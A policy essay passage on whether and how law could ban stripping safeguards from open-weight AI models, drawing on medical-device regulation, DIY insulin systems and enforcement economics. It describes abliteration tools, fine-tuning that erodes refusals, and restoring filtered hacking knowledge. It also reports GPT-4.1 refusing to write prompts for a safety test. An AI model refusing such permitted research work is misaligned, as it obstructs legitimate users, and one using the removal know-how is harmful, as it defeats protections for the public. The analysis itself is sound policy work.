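The FDA's list of harmless software changes consists mostly of maintenance, which doesn't include fine-tuning a model on Welsh text or medical notes. A law that copied the list would therefore treat thousands of hobbyists and small firms as manufacturers. The FDA's scheme, like the emissions rules, also needs a baseline to compare the altered product with, and open-weight models have no official one.

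The FDA has trouble telling servicing from remanufacturing even for hospital equipment. In a 2018 report, it concluded that most of the complaints and injury reports blaming poor servicing were actually about remanufacturing. After the 2024 guidance, RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported criticism that "significant change" was a subjective test, along with a manufacturers' group's complaint that many servicers were unregistered and unknown to the agency. Anonymous accounts that upload models would be even harder to find and register.

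### Doctors and off-label use

A doctor may use a device for a purpose the FDA never reviewed, which is called off-label use. Under the United States Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), device law does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer "any legally marketed device" for any condition, as long as the practitioner has a legitimate relationship with the patient. The FDA can still restrict a device's sale, distribution and labeling, and manufacturers may not promote unapproved uses.

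A dispute over electric shocks tested how far the protection goes. In 2020 the FDA banned devices that shock people to stop them from injuring themselves or attacking others, but left similar devices legal for other purposes. The Judge Rotenberg Center, a Massachusetts institution that used the shocks on disabled residents, and some residents' families challenged the ban. In 2021 the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled that the FDA could not ban "an otherwise legal device from a particular use", because such a ban would interfere with the practice of medicine.

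Congress then changed the law in December 2022, as part of a large spending act. FDA Law Blog's *Doctoring the Law* explains that the amendment lets the FDA ban a device "for one or more intended uses", after which the device no longer counts as legally marketed for those uses.

A removal ban could give trained security researchers a similar freedom to use stripped models, while forbidding companies to advertise the models for crime. But off-label use works because doctors are licensed, owe duties to a particular patient and can lose their license or face a lawsuit. AI research has no equivalent license, so the law would have to create one or rely on employers and universities to vouch for people. The protection for off-label use covers prescribing and administering a device that is already legal, but it probably doesn't entitle a doctor to build a new one, so it is a better precedent for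 using a stripped model than for making one.

### The European rule on modifiers

The European Union has a similar rule to the FDA's but sets a lower threshold. Under Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), a person takes on a manufacturer's obligations by selling a device under their own name, changing its intended purpose, or modifying it so that its compliance with the rules "may be affected". Even a minor modification counts if it might affect compliance. The EU's AI Act also places duties on some people who modify AI models.

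Article 16 exempts someone who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. A clinic can therefore adjust a wheelchair for one user without being treated as its manufacturer. An AI law could likewise exempt someone who adapts a model for one identified user, such as a hospital, and does not publish it.

Distributors that only translate the instructions or replace the outer packaging also avoid a manufacturer's obligations. They must mark the product with their name, address and what they did, and notify the original maker and the national authority at least 28 days before selling it. This is a useful precedent for accounts that compress and repost other people's models, because they also change little. Requiring them to give a real name and address would burden them far less than a manufacturer's obligations would, but might still discourage some of them.

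### Insulin systems that patients built themselves

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it. Too little can cause acids to build up in the blood, while too much can cause a coma or death. Many patients wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but until recently they had to read the sensor and set the pump themselves.

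In the early 2010s, patients and parents with programming skills began connecting glucose monitors to insulin pumps. Their software predicts the wearer's blood sugar and continuously adjusts the insulin. *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop* (Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) traces the movement, whose slogan was "We Are Not Waiting", to frustration with the slow pace of commercial devices. One of the most popular systems is Loop, an iPhone app. Its developers publish the source code, and each user has to build a working app from it.

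Home users and companies faced very different demands. Electronic Design's *Do-it-yourselfers aren’t waiting for artificial pancreas regulatory approval* notes that someone selling an artificial pancreas would fall under the FDA's jurisdiction, and that the pump maker Medtronic expected the application for its version to exceed 100,000 pages. The last major medical device law dated from 1976, when only large companies could make them. Make's *How to Know if the FDA Wants to Regulate Your Prototype* points out that Congress had not imagined people building devices at home and sharing the designs worldwide.

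Manufacturers were wary of users modifying their devices. In Endocrine Today's *As DIY ‘loopers’ reinvent artificial pancreas, endocrinologists confront safety, liability concerns* (2018), Medtronic's Francine Kaufman praised the DIY community's passion but discouraged modifying pumps and "the public sharing of therapy delivery hacks".

The FDA issued a public warning in May 2019 after a patient using a home-built system received an accidental insulin overdose. The patient survived, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019). The FDA accused manufacturers of "illegally marketing" unauthorized devices and components, including the glucose sensor in this case. It did not accuse patients of breaking the law, but advised them to talk to their doctors and use only devices it had reviewed.

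Three open-source projects replied that the overdose had happened outside the United States, AJMC reported. JDRF, a diabetes charity, called the warning "not unexpected" but noted that most people with type 1 diabetes miss their blood sugar goals anyway. One reported overdose is little evidence of how often these systems fail, because nobody knew exactly how many people used them. Even recent figures vary widely. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, a September 2026 article, cites at least 3,262 self-reported users by March 2024, while *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* (2025) gives an estimate of more than 10,000.

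Better evidence came from a randomized trial published in 2022. Researchers assigned 97 patients, 48 of them children, to either an open-source system (44 people) or a pump and sensor without the automatic dosing (53 people). Everyone knew which treatment they had. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of the day that a patient's blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter.

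| Group | Time in range at the start | Time in range at 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours and 21 minutes more in range each day. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

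The trial shows that the software worked well, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when patients assemble a system alone, because the researchers supplied a combination of a modified app, a sensor and a pump that was not yet in commercial production. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop on their own or with the community's instructions. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months, a smaller gain than in the trial. The study had no comparison group, and its participants were already managing their diabetes fairly well.

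### How a home-built system became a legal product

In 2018, the nonprofit Tidepool decided to seek FDA clearance for a version of Loop. Its founder, Howard Look, has a daughter with type 1 diabetes. Tidepool moved the volunteers' code into a formal quality system and gave the FDA results from an observational study. The agency cleared Tidepool Loop on January 23, 2023, after 767 days, according to the 510k Database's *K203689 Tidepool Loop*. Tidepool qualified for this relatively quick route because it could show that its app was substantially equivalent to another company's automatic insulin controller, which was already on the market.

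Clearance didn't immediately give patients a product because, as Downey and colleagues explain, no pump on the market was authorized to work with the app. The twiist pump, which uses Tidepool's software, received clearance in 2024, and HME News' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide* later reported that it was on sale across the country.

Tidepool's code remains public, and anyone may copy and change it. But Tidepool needs new FDA clearance before it can put a significant change to the dosing algorithm into the official product. So the same code can have an FDA-cleared version and many unofficial ones. Patients gained from both, because the home-built systems provided the design and much of the evidence for the cleared one.

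This history is a good argument against banning the act of modification itself. If the law had forbidden patients to alter their own pumps, Tidepool might have had no working system to submit. It is a weaker argument for letting people post models stripped of their safeguards, because Loop's volunteers share source code that each user must build into an app, whereas most people who want a stripped model can download a finished one.

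### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI software may want to retrain it often, but under ordinary device rules each significant change can require a new application. The spending act of December 2022 addressed this by allowing predetermined change control plans, which let a maker get approval for future changes along with the device itself.

In guidance on AI software completed in December 2024, the FDA recommended that such a plan describe the changes the maker intends to make, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors in lung scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least as many tumors in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. The company would not need to ask the FDA again before releasing a version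 that passed. The plan would not cover a version that failed or one meant to find a different disease.

Tidepool has a less formal arrangement. Its clearance did not include an official change control plan, according to the 510(k) database, but Look told T1D Exchange that Tidepool and the FDA had agreed on steps for adding any new pump or sensor. If Tidepool follows those steps, he said, it does not have to "submit to the FDA again."

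An open-weight developer or a regulator could similarly publish a list of permitted changes to a model. It might include translation, compression and fine-tuning for a particular profession, each with a test to run afterwards. Someone who fine-tuned a model on medical notes would check whether it still refused a standard set of dangerous requests. If it did, they could publish it without further duties. This would help people who weaken refusals by accident, because they could follow a procedure instead of having to prove their intent.

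However, the plans would need considerable adaptation. They cover changes that a manufacturer makes to its own product, and the FDA knows who that manufacturer is. An open-weight model can have thousands of modifiers who never agreed to any plan, and no developer could foresee everything they might want to do. A list of changes would work better as a safe harbor, which exempts those changes from punishment, than as a complete list of what people may do.

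### When the risk falls on strangers

A patient who alters a pump has a strong reason to be careful, because a mistake may kill them. They also receive the benefit, so it is reasonable to let them decide whether the risk is worth taking. Neither point applies to someone who removes a model's safeguards to plan an attack, because the attacker wants the benefit and intends other people to suffer the harm.

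Home-built insulin systems can also endanger people other than their builders. Parents build them for children who can't judge the risk themselves, and a driver whose blood sugar falls too low can injure others. Moore, Quigley and Roberts conclude that, without a test case, it is unclear who would be liable under British law if a home-built system harmed a child. By contrast, much private use of AI models without their safeguards, such as writing fiction, endangers nobody.

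For medical devices, whether the altered device is sold is a fairly good guide to who is at risk. People who alter a device for their own use mostly endanger themselves, while a company that sells altered devices endangers its customers. This is a poor guide for AI models, because the most dangerous user may be a terrorist who strips a model of its safeguards at home and shares it with nobody. A law based on device rules would not prohibit that. It could still make already stripped models harder to find, which would matter most for attackers who lack the skill or patience to make their own.

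## Can the law define the removal of a safeguard?

A removal ban has to cover people who deliberately strip safeguards from a model without also covering the far larger number who change models for other reasons. Legislators could probably define deliberate removal well enough, since the people who do it usually advertise the result. They would have more trouble with models that lose their refusals by accident or never had any. A definition based on removal fits worst when the developer's safeguard was to leave dangerous knowledge out of training, because the model then contains no safeguard to remove.

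### Losing refusals by accident

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe the early evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 2, on general collections of harmless questions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses. Other researchers got a similar result by training a model on grade-school math.

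Fraser and colleagues tested how reliably fine-tuning on harmless data makes models comply with unsafe requests. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two harmless datasets, ran each combination five times, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every combination. They also trained one model on its own answers to the same questions, and it became much less harmful than when it was trained on answers written by people. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from the new material rather than from the training process itself.

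One explanation is that safety training is shallow. According to research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), it mainly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the weights, so later training on almost anything can disturb it.

Medical models are a useful test case because hospitals have good reasons to want them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test of medical safety, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. Medical training lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. But in *MedRiskEval* (2025), the MediPhi family of medical models still refused nearly 100% of unsafe requests in one test, about the same rate as the model they came from.

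A person who fine-tunes a model can also limit or repair the damage to its safeguards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a training method that preserves more of the model's refusals and makes it only slightly worse at its new task. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing the fine-tuned model afterwards by transferring into it the part of the original model responsible for refusing. If such methods become routine, a law could reasonably require a company to test its model and repair it. Requiring this of everyone now would be harsh, since Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers don't know they have weakened a safeguard.

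### Base models, mistaken refusals and compressed copies

A base model has had no safety training, so someone who publishes one has removed nothing, even if it answers as many dangerous questions as a model stripped of its safeguards. The same is true of someone who trains a base model to follow instructions but not to refuse, though the result may be hard to tell from a stripped model. Some developers publish the base version alongside the finished one, so a ban limited to removal would still allow people to make such models from it.

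Some refusals are also mistakes. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested whether models would refuse harmful orders to a hospital robot, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to write the test orders. For three of the nine kinds of misconduct, it refused five times in a row. Its caution was understandable, but it obstructed a safety test, and the researchers had to use a smaller model that complied.

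Nakao and Takemoto also wrote a harmless counterpart to each order, to count how often a model rejects safe instructions as dangerous. A hospital might want to train its model to stop doing this, or to stop refusing a pharmacist's questions about overdoses. A statute that protected every refusal would make either change illegal. If the statute protected only correct refusals, judges would have to decide which ones were correct, so it would be simpler to list the subjects on which refusals are protected.

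People can weaken a model's refusals without fine-tuning it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions merging two models, compressing a model, and pruning parts of it as changes that can impair safety. The effect may depend on how heavily a model is compressed, since Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which very heavy compression left models more vulnerable than milder compression did. Most people who compress a model to run it at home probably aren't thinking about its refusals.

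### Four definitions and an invented example

In an invented example, a developer publishes a model that refuses 95 of 100 harmful test requests. A hospital fine-tunes it on medical notes, and the new version refuses 70. A hobbyist deliberately removes the original model's safeguards, and that version refuses 3. The developer has also published the base model, which refuses 10.

A legislature could define the offense in at least four ways:

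- By purpose: changing a model in order to weaken its refusals.
- By measured effect: making any change that lowers the number of refusals by more than a set amount, here 20 out of 100.
- By the resulting product: making or supplying a model that refuses too few requests, here fewer than 50 out of 100.
- By dangerous capability: making or supplying a model that is able to give serious help with listed harms, such as building a biological weapon, whatever it refuses.

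| Definition | Original (95) | Medical version (70) | Stripped version (3) | Base model (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Legal | Legal | Illegal | Legal |
| Measured effect | Legal | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| Resulting product | Legal | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Dangerous capability | Depends on its abilities | Depends on its abilities | Depends on its abilities | Depends on its abilities |

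A definition based on purpose gives the result most people would want for the hospital and the hobbyist. *SPQR* (2025), a paper on image models, describes accidental weakening of safeguards in terms that a drafter could adapt into a defense. The description covers someone who trains a model on harmless data by an ordinary method, without aiming to bring harmful content back.

Deliberate removal of a safeguard would be hard to prove. A ban would give uploaders a reason to stop labeling their models "abliterated". Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a person could choose a dataset for that effect and describe the result as a math tutor. Fraser and colleagues warn that malicious users can exploit this weakness.

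A purpose test would also need exemptions for people with good motives, such as researchers or a hospital that wants fewer mistaken refusals. It might not cover someone who compresses and reposts the hobbyist's model without meaning to weaken its safeguards.

A definition based on measured effect doesn't require anyone to prove what the hobbyist was thinking, but it makes the hospital an offender. Raising the limit from 20 lost refusals to 50 would protect the hospital, but it would also let two people legally remove nearly all of a model's refusals in turn. The first could take the model from 95 refusals to 49 and the second from 49 to 3, each removing only 46. If the law instead compared every version with the original, the second person would be held partly responsible for what the first one removed. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight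 models for harmful purposes.

The rule is also strictest for people who start with a well-protected model. Someone who cuts a weakly protected model's refusals from 20 to 3 has removed only 17, which is under the limit of 20, but the resulting model complies with requests as readily as the hobbyist's.

If the law limited the share of harmful requests a model could fulfill, chance would decide some cases. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. If the legal limit fell between those figures, two people who did the same thing would get different verdicts.

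The test adds its own error. If the 100 requests are a random sample from a much larger set, the usual 95% margin of error for a model that refuses 70 of them is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9 percentage points either way. The hospital's true loss could therefore be on either side of the 20-point limit, while the hobbyist's obviously isn't. A test with 1,000 requests would cut the margin to about 3 points. It would do nothing about the random seed, or about the lack of an official baseline like the one for a certified truck. Nor would it settle what counts as harmful compliance. One of the models Fraser and colleagues tested "fulfilled" a request for hate speech with an essentially harmless reply.

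Defining removal by the **resulting product** lets an investigator test a file without knowing who changed it, or whether anyone did. That makes this definition the easiest to use against suppliers, but it outlaws the base model and could also outlaw many models as their developers published them. In Nakao and Takemoto's test of harmful orders to a hospital robot, the median open-weight model responded unethically to 72.8% of the orders, compared with 23.7% for the median proprietary model. These figures don't carry over directly to questions about nerve gas, but a rule against any model that responded unethically to more than half of the orders would have banned most of the open-weight models tested.

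The problem also arises with far more capable models. NIST, the US standards agency, reports a joint US and British government evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The evaluation found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or attempting other offensive hacking. An intact Kimi K3 might fail a product test on hacking, and removing its safeguards would change little in that area.

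A definition based on **dangerous capability** is the closest to the harm that lawmakers worry about. It would let a novelist use a model with no refusals, provided the model couldn't give useful information about weapons. China has proposed similar rules for exports. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), draft rules from October would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities.

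But the original model and the hobbyist's version contain the same knowledge, so a law about what a model is able to do treats them alike. It would ban publishing capable open-weight models, whether or not anyone strips their safeguards. A drafter could avoid this by counting only the help a user gets by asking plainly. The original would then be legal and the stripped version illegal, but the rule would become a product test limited to dangerous subjects.

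The most workable wording probably combines these definitions. A person who changes a model would be liable only for deliberately weakening its refusals on a short list of grave subjects. A supplier would be liable for knowingly offering a model changed in this way. A measured drop in refusals would serve as evidence but would not itself be an offense. The wording names no technique, which avoids the bump stock problem. It would make the hobbyist liable but not the hospital. The base model would remain legal, which is a gap, and legislators would have to decide whether to regulate models that nobody has tampered with.

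### Does a safeguard have to be strong?

Copyright law protects a lock that "effectively controls access" to a work even if the lock is easy to break. A removal ban could follow that rule, or it could protect only safeguards that resist tampering. The second rule would protect almost no safeguards today. Fraser and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which deliberate fine-tuning reduced several models' refusals of unsafe requests from 100% to about 1%.

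Researchers are trying to build models that keep their safeguards through later training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey published in March 2026, finds that progress has been limited. Papers on new defenses often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But when other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, the best last for only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The longer-lasting defenses also tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

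Even a large improvement might add little protection. An attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to the survey. It also says that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering a nuisance.

There is a reasonable case for protecting even weak safeguards. A weak lock is no defense to burglary, and a legal rule adds more where the technical protection is poor. Under such a rule, a company that wants to sell a model without its safeguards has to worry about being sued, however easy they were to remove.

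But a law that protected any safeguard would reward token ones. A developer could add weak refusals, call the model protected, and rely on prosecutors to deter people from removing them. The survey already warns that poor testing could encourage developers to "game evaluations with superficial safeguards".

A sensible compromise would require a safeguard to work in ordinary use, but not to survive an attack. A developer might have to show, for example, that the model refuses at least 90 of 100 plainly worded requests on the listed subjects. The invented original model would qualify. Kimi K3's safeguards against hacking probably would not, and there seems little reason to punish someone for removing a safeguard that wasn't working.

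### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defenses added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities. They also caution that nobody knows how well such measures work against real attackers.

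According to the survey, filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, and it seems to work best when a developer removes material on a whole scientific field. It works less well on niche scientific topics and does little to control general tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power used in training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

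Hacking is difficult to filter because the skills that help an attacker break into a system also help its owner secure it. Moonshot tried to filter it in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that anyone could download the model.

According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding work.

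Moonshot then measured the difference with an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model had up to three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for several models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, with hacking material removed | 81.0% |
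| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The 90.5% score belongs to a separate, unfiltered version that Moonshot trained for comparison, not to the released model. That version gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and filtering removed 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth. The filtering had a real effect, but the model that people can download is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

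The effect may be small partly because Moonshot started late. The company describes K3.1 Pro on its Kimi website as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the newer model presumably kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. In the more successful biology experiments, researchers began excluding the material at an earlier stage.

### Adding what was never there

Suppose someone fine-tunes K3.1 Pro on the kind of material that Moonshot left out, and its score rises from 81% to 90%. That person has undone the company's precaution by adding knowledge to the model. The downloaded file contained no refusal behavior or lock to remove, so a statute that forbids people to "remove", "disable" or "bypass" a safeguard would probably not apply.

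A drafter could define a safeguard to include deliberate gaps in a model's knowledge, and define removal to include filling them. But anyone fine-tuning the model would have to know where the gaps are. Moonshot announced its filtering, but according to the survey, developers' documentation often omits basic facts such as how much data they filtered out. Developers also leave material out for reasons other than safety, for example because it is badly written, expensive or under copyright. The law could reasonably protect only gaps that the developer had publicly declared to be safeguards.

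Even then, the law would produce odd results. Anyone who trained K3.1 Pro up to 85% on Moonshot's test would be breaking the law, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scores 85.7%, would be legal because its developer had declared no such gap. A university that trained both models on the same hacking course would commit an offense only with K3.1 Pro. A firm might also restore some of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by accident if it fine-tuned the model on its own code, because that ability grew out of general coding data.

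Removal is hardest to define when nobody changes the model. The survey describes an experiment with a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats. It could still answer questions about them effectively when the researchers gave it a document containing the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. A user who does this changes none of the weights, so a removal ban could forbid it only by regulating what people may give a model to read.

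Other laws cover additions according to what the altered thing is for. A pistol becomes a machine gun when someone adds a switch, and the British offense on abuse images covers adapting an image generator by training it to do something new. A similar AI law would forbid adapting any model for a listed purpose, such as developing a biological weapon. It would apply equally to filtered and unfiltered models, and prosecutors would not have to show that the model ever had a safeguard.

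Such a law would work much better for safeguards against biological weapons than for safeguards against hacking. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to build a model that helps make a pathogen deadlier, but security firms train models to find and exploit software flaws so that they can fix them. Moonshot defends open models partly by arguing that they help organizations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

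## Could a removal ban be enforced?

A removal ban would be fairly easy to enforce against a company that openly sells models stripped of their safeguards, and almost impossible to enforce against someone who strips a model at home and tells nobody. Between those extremes, a stripped model often passes through several people and companies, who leave very different amounts of evidence.

### From a home computer to the user

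Ohio and US federal law would apply to a hobbyist in Ohio who strips the refusals from a Qwen3 model on a private computer, but investigators would normally have no reason to suspect anything. Michigan Public reports that Heretic, a free removal tool written by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says a laptop costing about $400 is enough. The original download was lawful and looks like everyone else's. The altered file and the removal software stay on one disk, which police would need a warrant to search.

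Once the hobbyist uploads the model to Hugging Face, anyone can see the account name, the date and usually a description that calls the model "abliterated". An investigator can download the file, compare it with the original and test it. Dropping the label would not hide the model completely. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found uncensored models partly by tracing which models were fine-tuned, merged or compressed from others. Connecting the account to a person is harder. American authorities could demand the account's email address and connection records from the site, but these may not identify the hobbyist if they took a little care.

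Suppose an account holder in Vietnam then compresses the model and reposts it. Congress could write the ban to cover anyone who supplies Americans, but a trial would require extradition, and extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. The first country to pass a removal ban would therefore have trouble prosecuting foreigners. The United States could still order an American website, such as Hugging Face, to delete the file.

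Some people pay to use a stripped model on a company's servers rather than download it. This arrangement leaves the most evidence, including a website, payment records and a contract with a data center. The company is subject to the law of its home country and often to the laws of the countries where it sells.

A user in Canada who downloads the hobbyist's model leaves a record of the download at most. The model then works without an internet connection, so neither its developer nor the police can see the requests. Investigators would have to learn about them some other way. In one case reported by Michigan Public, the evidence was a person's claim in a pro-ISIS chat room to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. If police searched that person's computer and found a model with its safeguards removed, a possession ban would let them charge the person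 before an attack, but it wouldn't have helped them find the suspect.

### What Hugging Face does now

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and does not forbid models stripped of their safeguards as such. According to Stokel-Walker, its policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can do some of these things, but its maker may not have designed it for them. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the policy allows the company to remove content and suspend accounts. Hugging Face also reserves the power to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, so it could probably remove every stripped model without changing its rules.

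In practice, Hugging Face removes few stripped models. In early October 2026, it took down a stripped version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, who claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts still advertised models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

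Hugging Face's record on image models also suggests that it enforces its policy loosely. The policy calls consent a core value, yet *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests, in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Users can report a repository, but a report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page. This is good for transparency, but it also alerts anyone who wants to save a copy that the repository may be removed.

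A removal ban might not force Hugging Face to do more. Section 230, which protected eBay, would probably give the company a defense against civil suits over models its users upload. The law does not block federal criminal prosecutions, though, and Congress could write an exception to it.

### A seller in Palo Alto

Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, could not easily use that defense because it makes the product itself. It is also easy to find. Its website, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, has a price list and a sign-up page, and offers the model to security testers, content moderation teams, machine learning researchers and defense contractors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT license after a two-week delay for safety evaluation, so Z.ai probably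 has no complaint under its license.

The customers Abliteration describes have a real problem. A content moderation team may need thousands of examples of harassment to train a filter, and an ordinary model may refuse to write them. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

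Abliteration sets some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and that they can't generate images or video. The website also offers a "Policy Gateway", which checks each request against rules the customer writes and can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate it. This could stop an employee from misusing the model at work, but it offers little protection against a customer who wants to cause harm, because that customer writes the rules.

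Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the business a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a gray market in models without safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 give the critics some support. Its researchers made their own stripped version and ran it through three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original scored about 90% on each test, while the stripped version scored 3%, 2% and 12% and kept most of its abilities. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview,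 which Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release publicly, managed 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it did not test Abliteration's product. Its results show what customers could do with a similar model, but not that any customer has done it.

An investigator would have trouble finding out how a customer used Abliteration's model, because the company advertises "zero retention by default" on its website. Companies doing confidential security work want this policy, but it could also leave little evidence of a crime. Prosecutors wouldn't need that evidence under a supply ban. They would only have to prove that Abliteration knowingly offered a model with its safeguards removed, which the company states on its website.

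### Detection times penalty

A simple way to estimate how strongly a ban deters someone is to multiply the chance of punishment by the size of the penalty:

$$\text{expected penalty} = \text{chance of detection and punishment} \times \text{penalty}$$

A person who cares only about money will break the ban if doing so is worth more than the expected penalty. The numbers in this table are invented.

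| Who breaks the ban | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Expected penalty | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who strips a model at home | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $0.05 | $50 |
| Hobbyist who posts it from an anonymous account | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 | $50 |
| Hobbyist who posts it under a real name | 1 in 20 | $5,000 | $250 | $50 |
| Company that sells access to it | 3 in 5 | $2 million | $1.2 million | $500,000 |

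The expected fine for a hobbyist at home is five cents, so the ban deters almost none of them. To deter them through the penalty alone, legislators would have to raise the fine to $5 million, which no court would want to impose for something so minor. The alternative is to raise the chance of punishment a thousandfold, to 1 in 100. Police could hardly do that without scanning the files on people's own computers.

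The company faces an expected penalty of more than twice its profit, so it should stop selling or change its product. If it moved abroad and its chance of punishment fell to 1 in 50, the expected penalty would be only $40,000. But it would also lose customers, since defense contractors and large companies tend to avoid suppliers whose product is illegal.

A hobbyist's decision to post a model depends almost entirely on anonymity. For the same model and the same fine, the expected penalty is $250 under a real name and $5 under a false one. The most likely result of a ban might therefore be that hobbyists keep posting but stop using their real names, which would make them harder to trace than they are now.

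The calculation leaves out two groups. Many people obey laws without estimating their chance of getting caught, and universities and established companies usually do so as a matter of policy. The ban would stop them even if nobody enforced it. The second group is people planning a mass killing, who already risk life in prison and won't be deterred by a $5,000 fine.

### Would a ban bind only the law-abiding?

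Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that a US ban on open-weight models would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would still download the models. "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes," Peng wrote.

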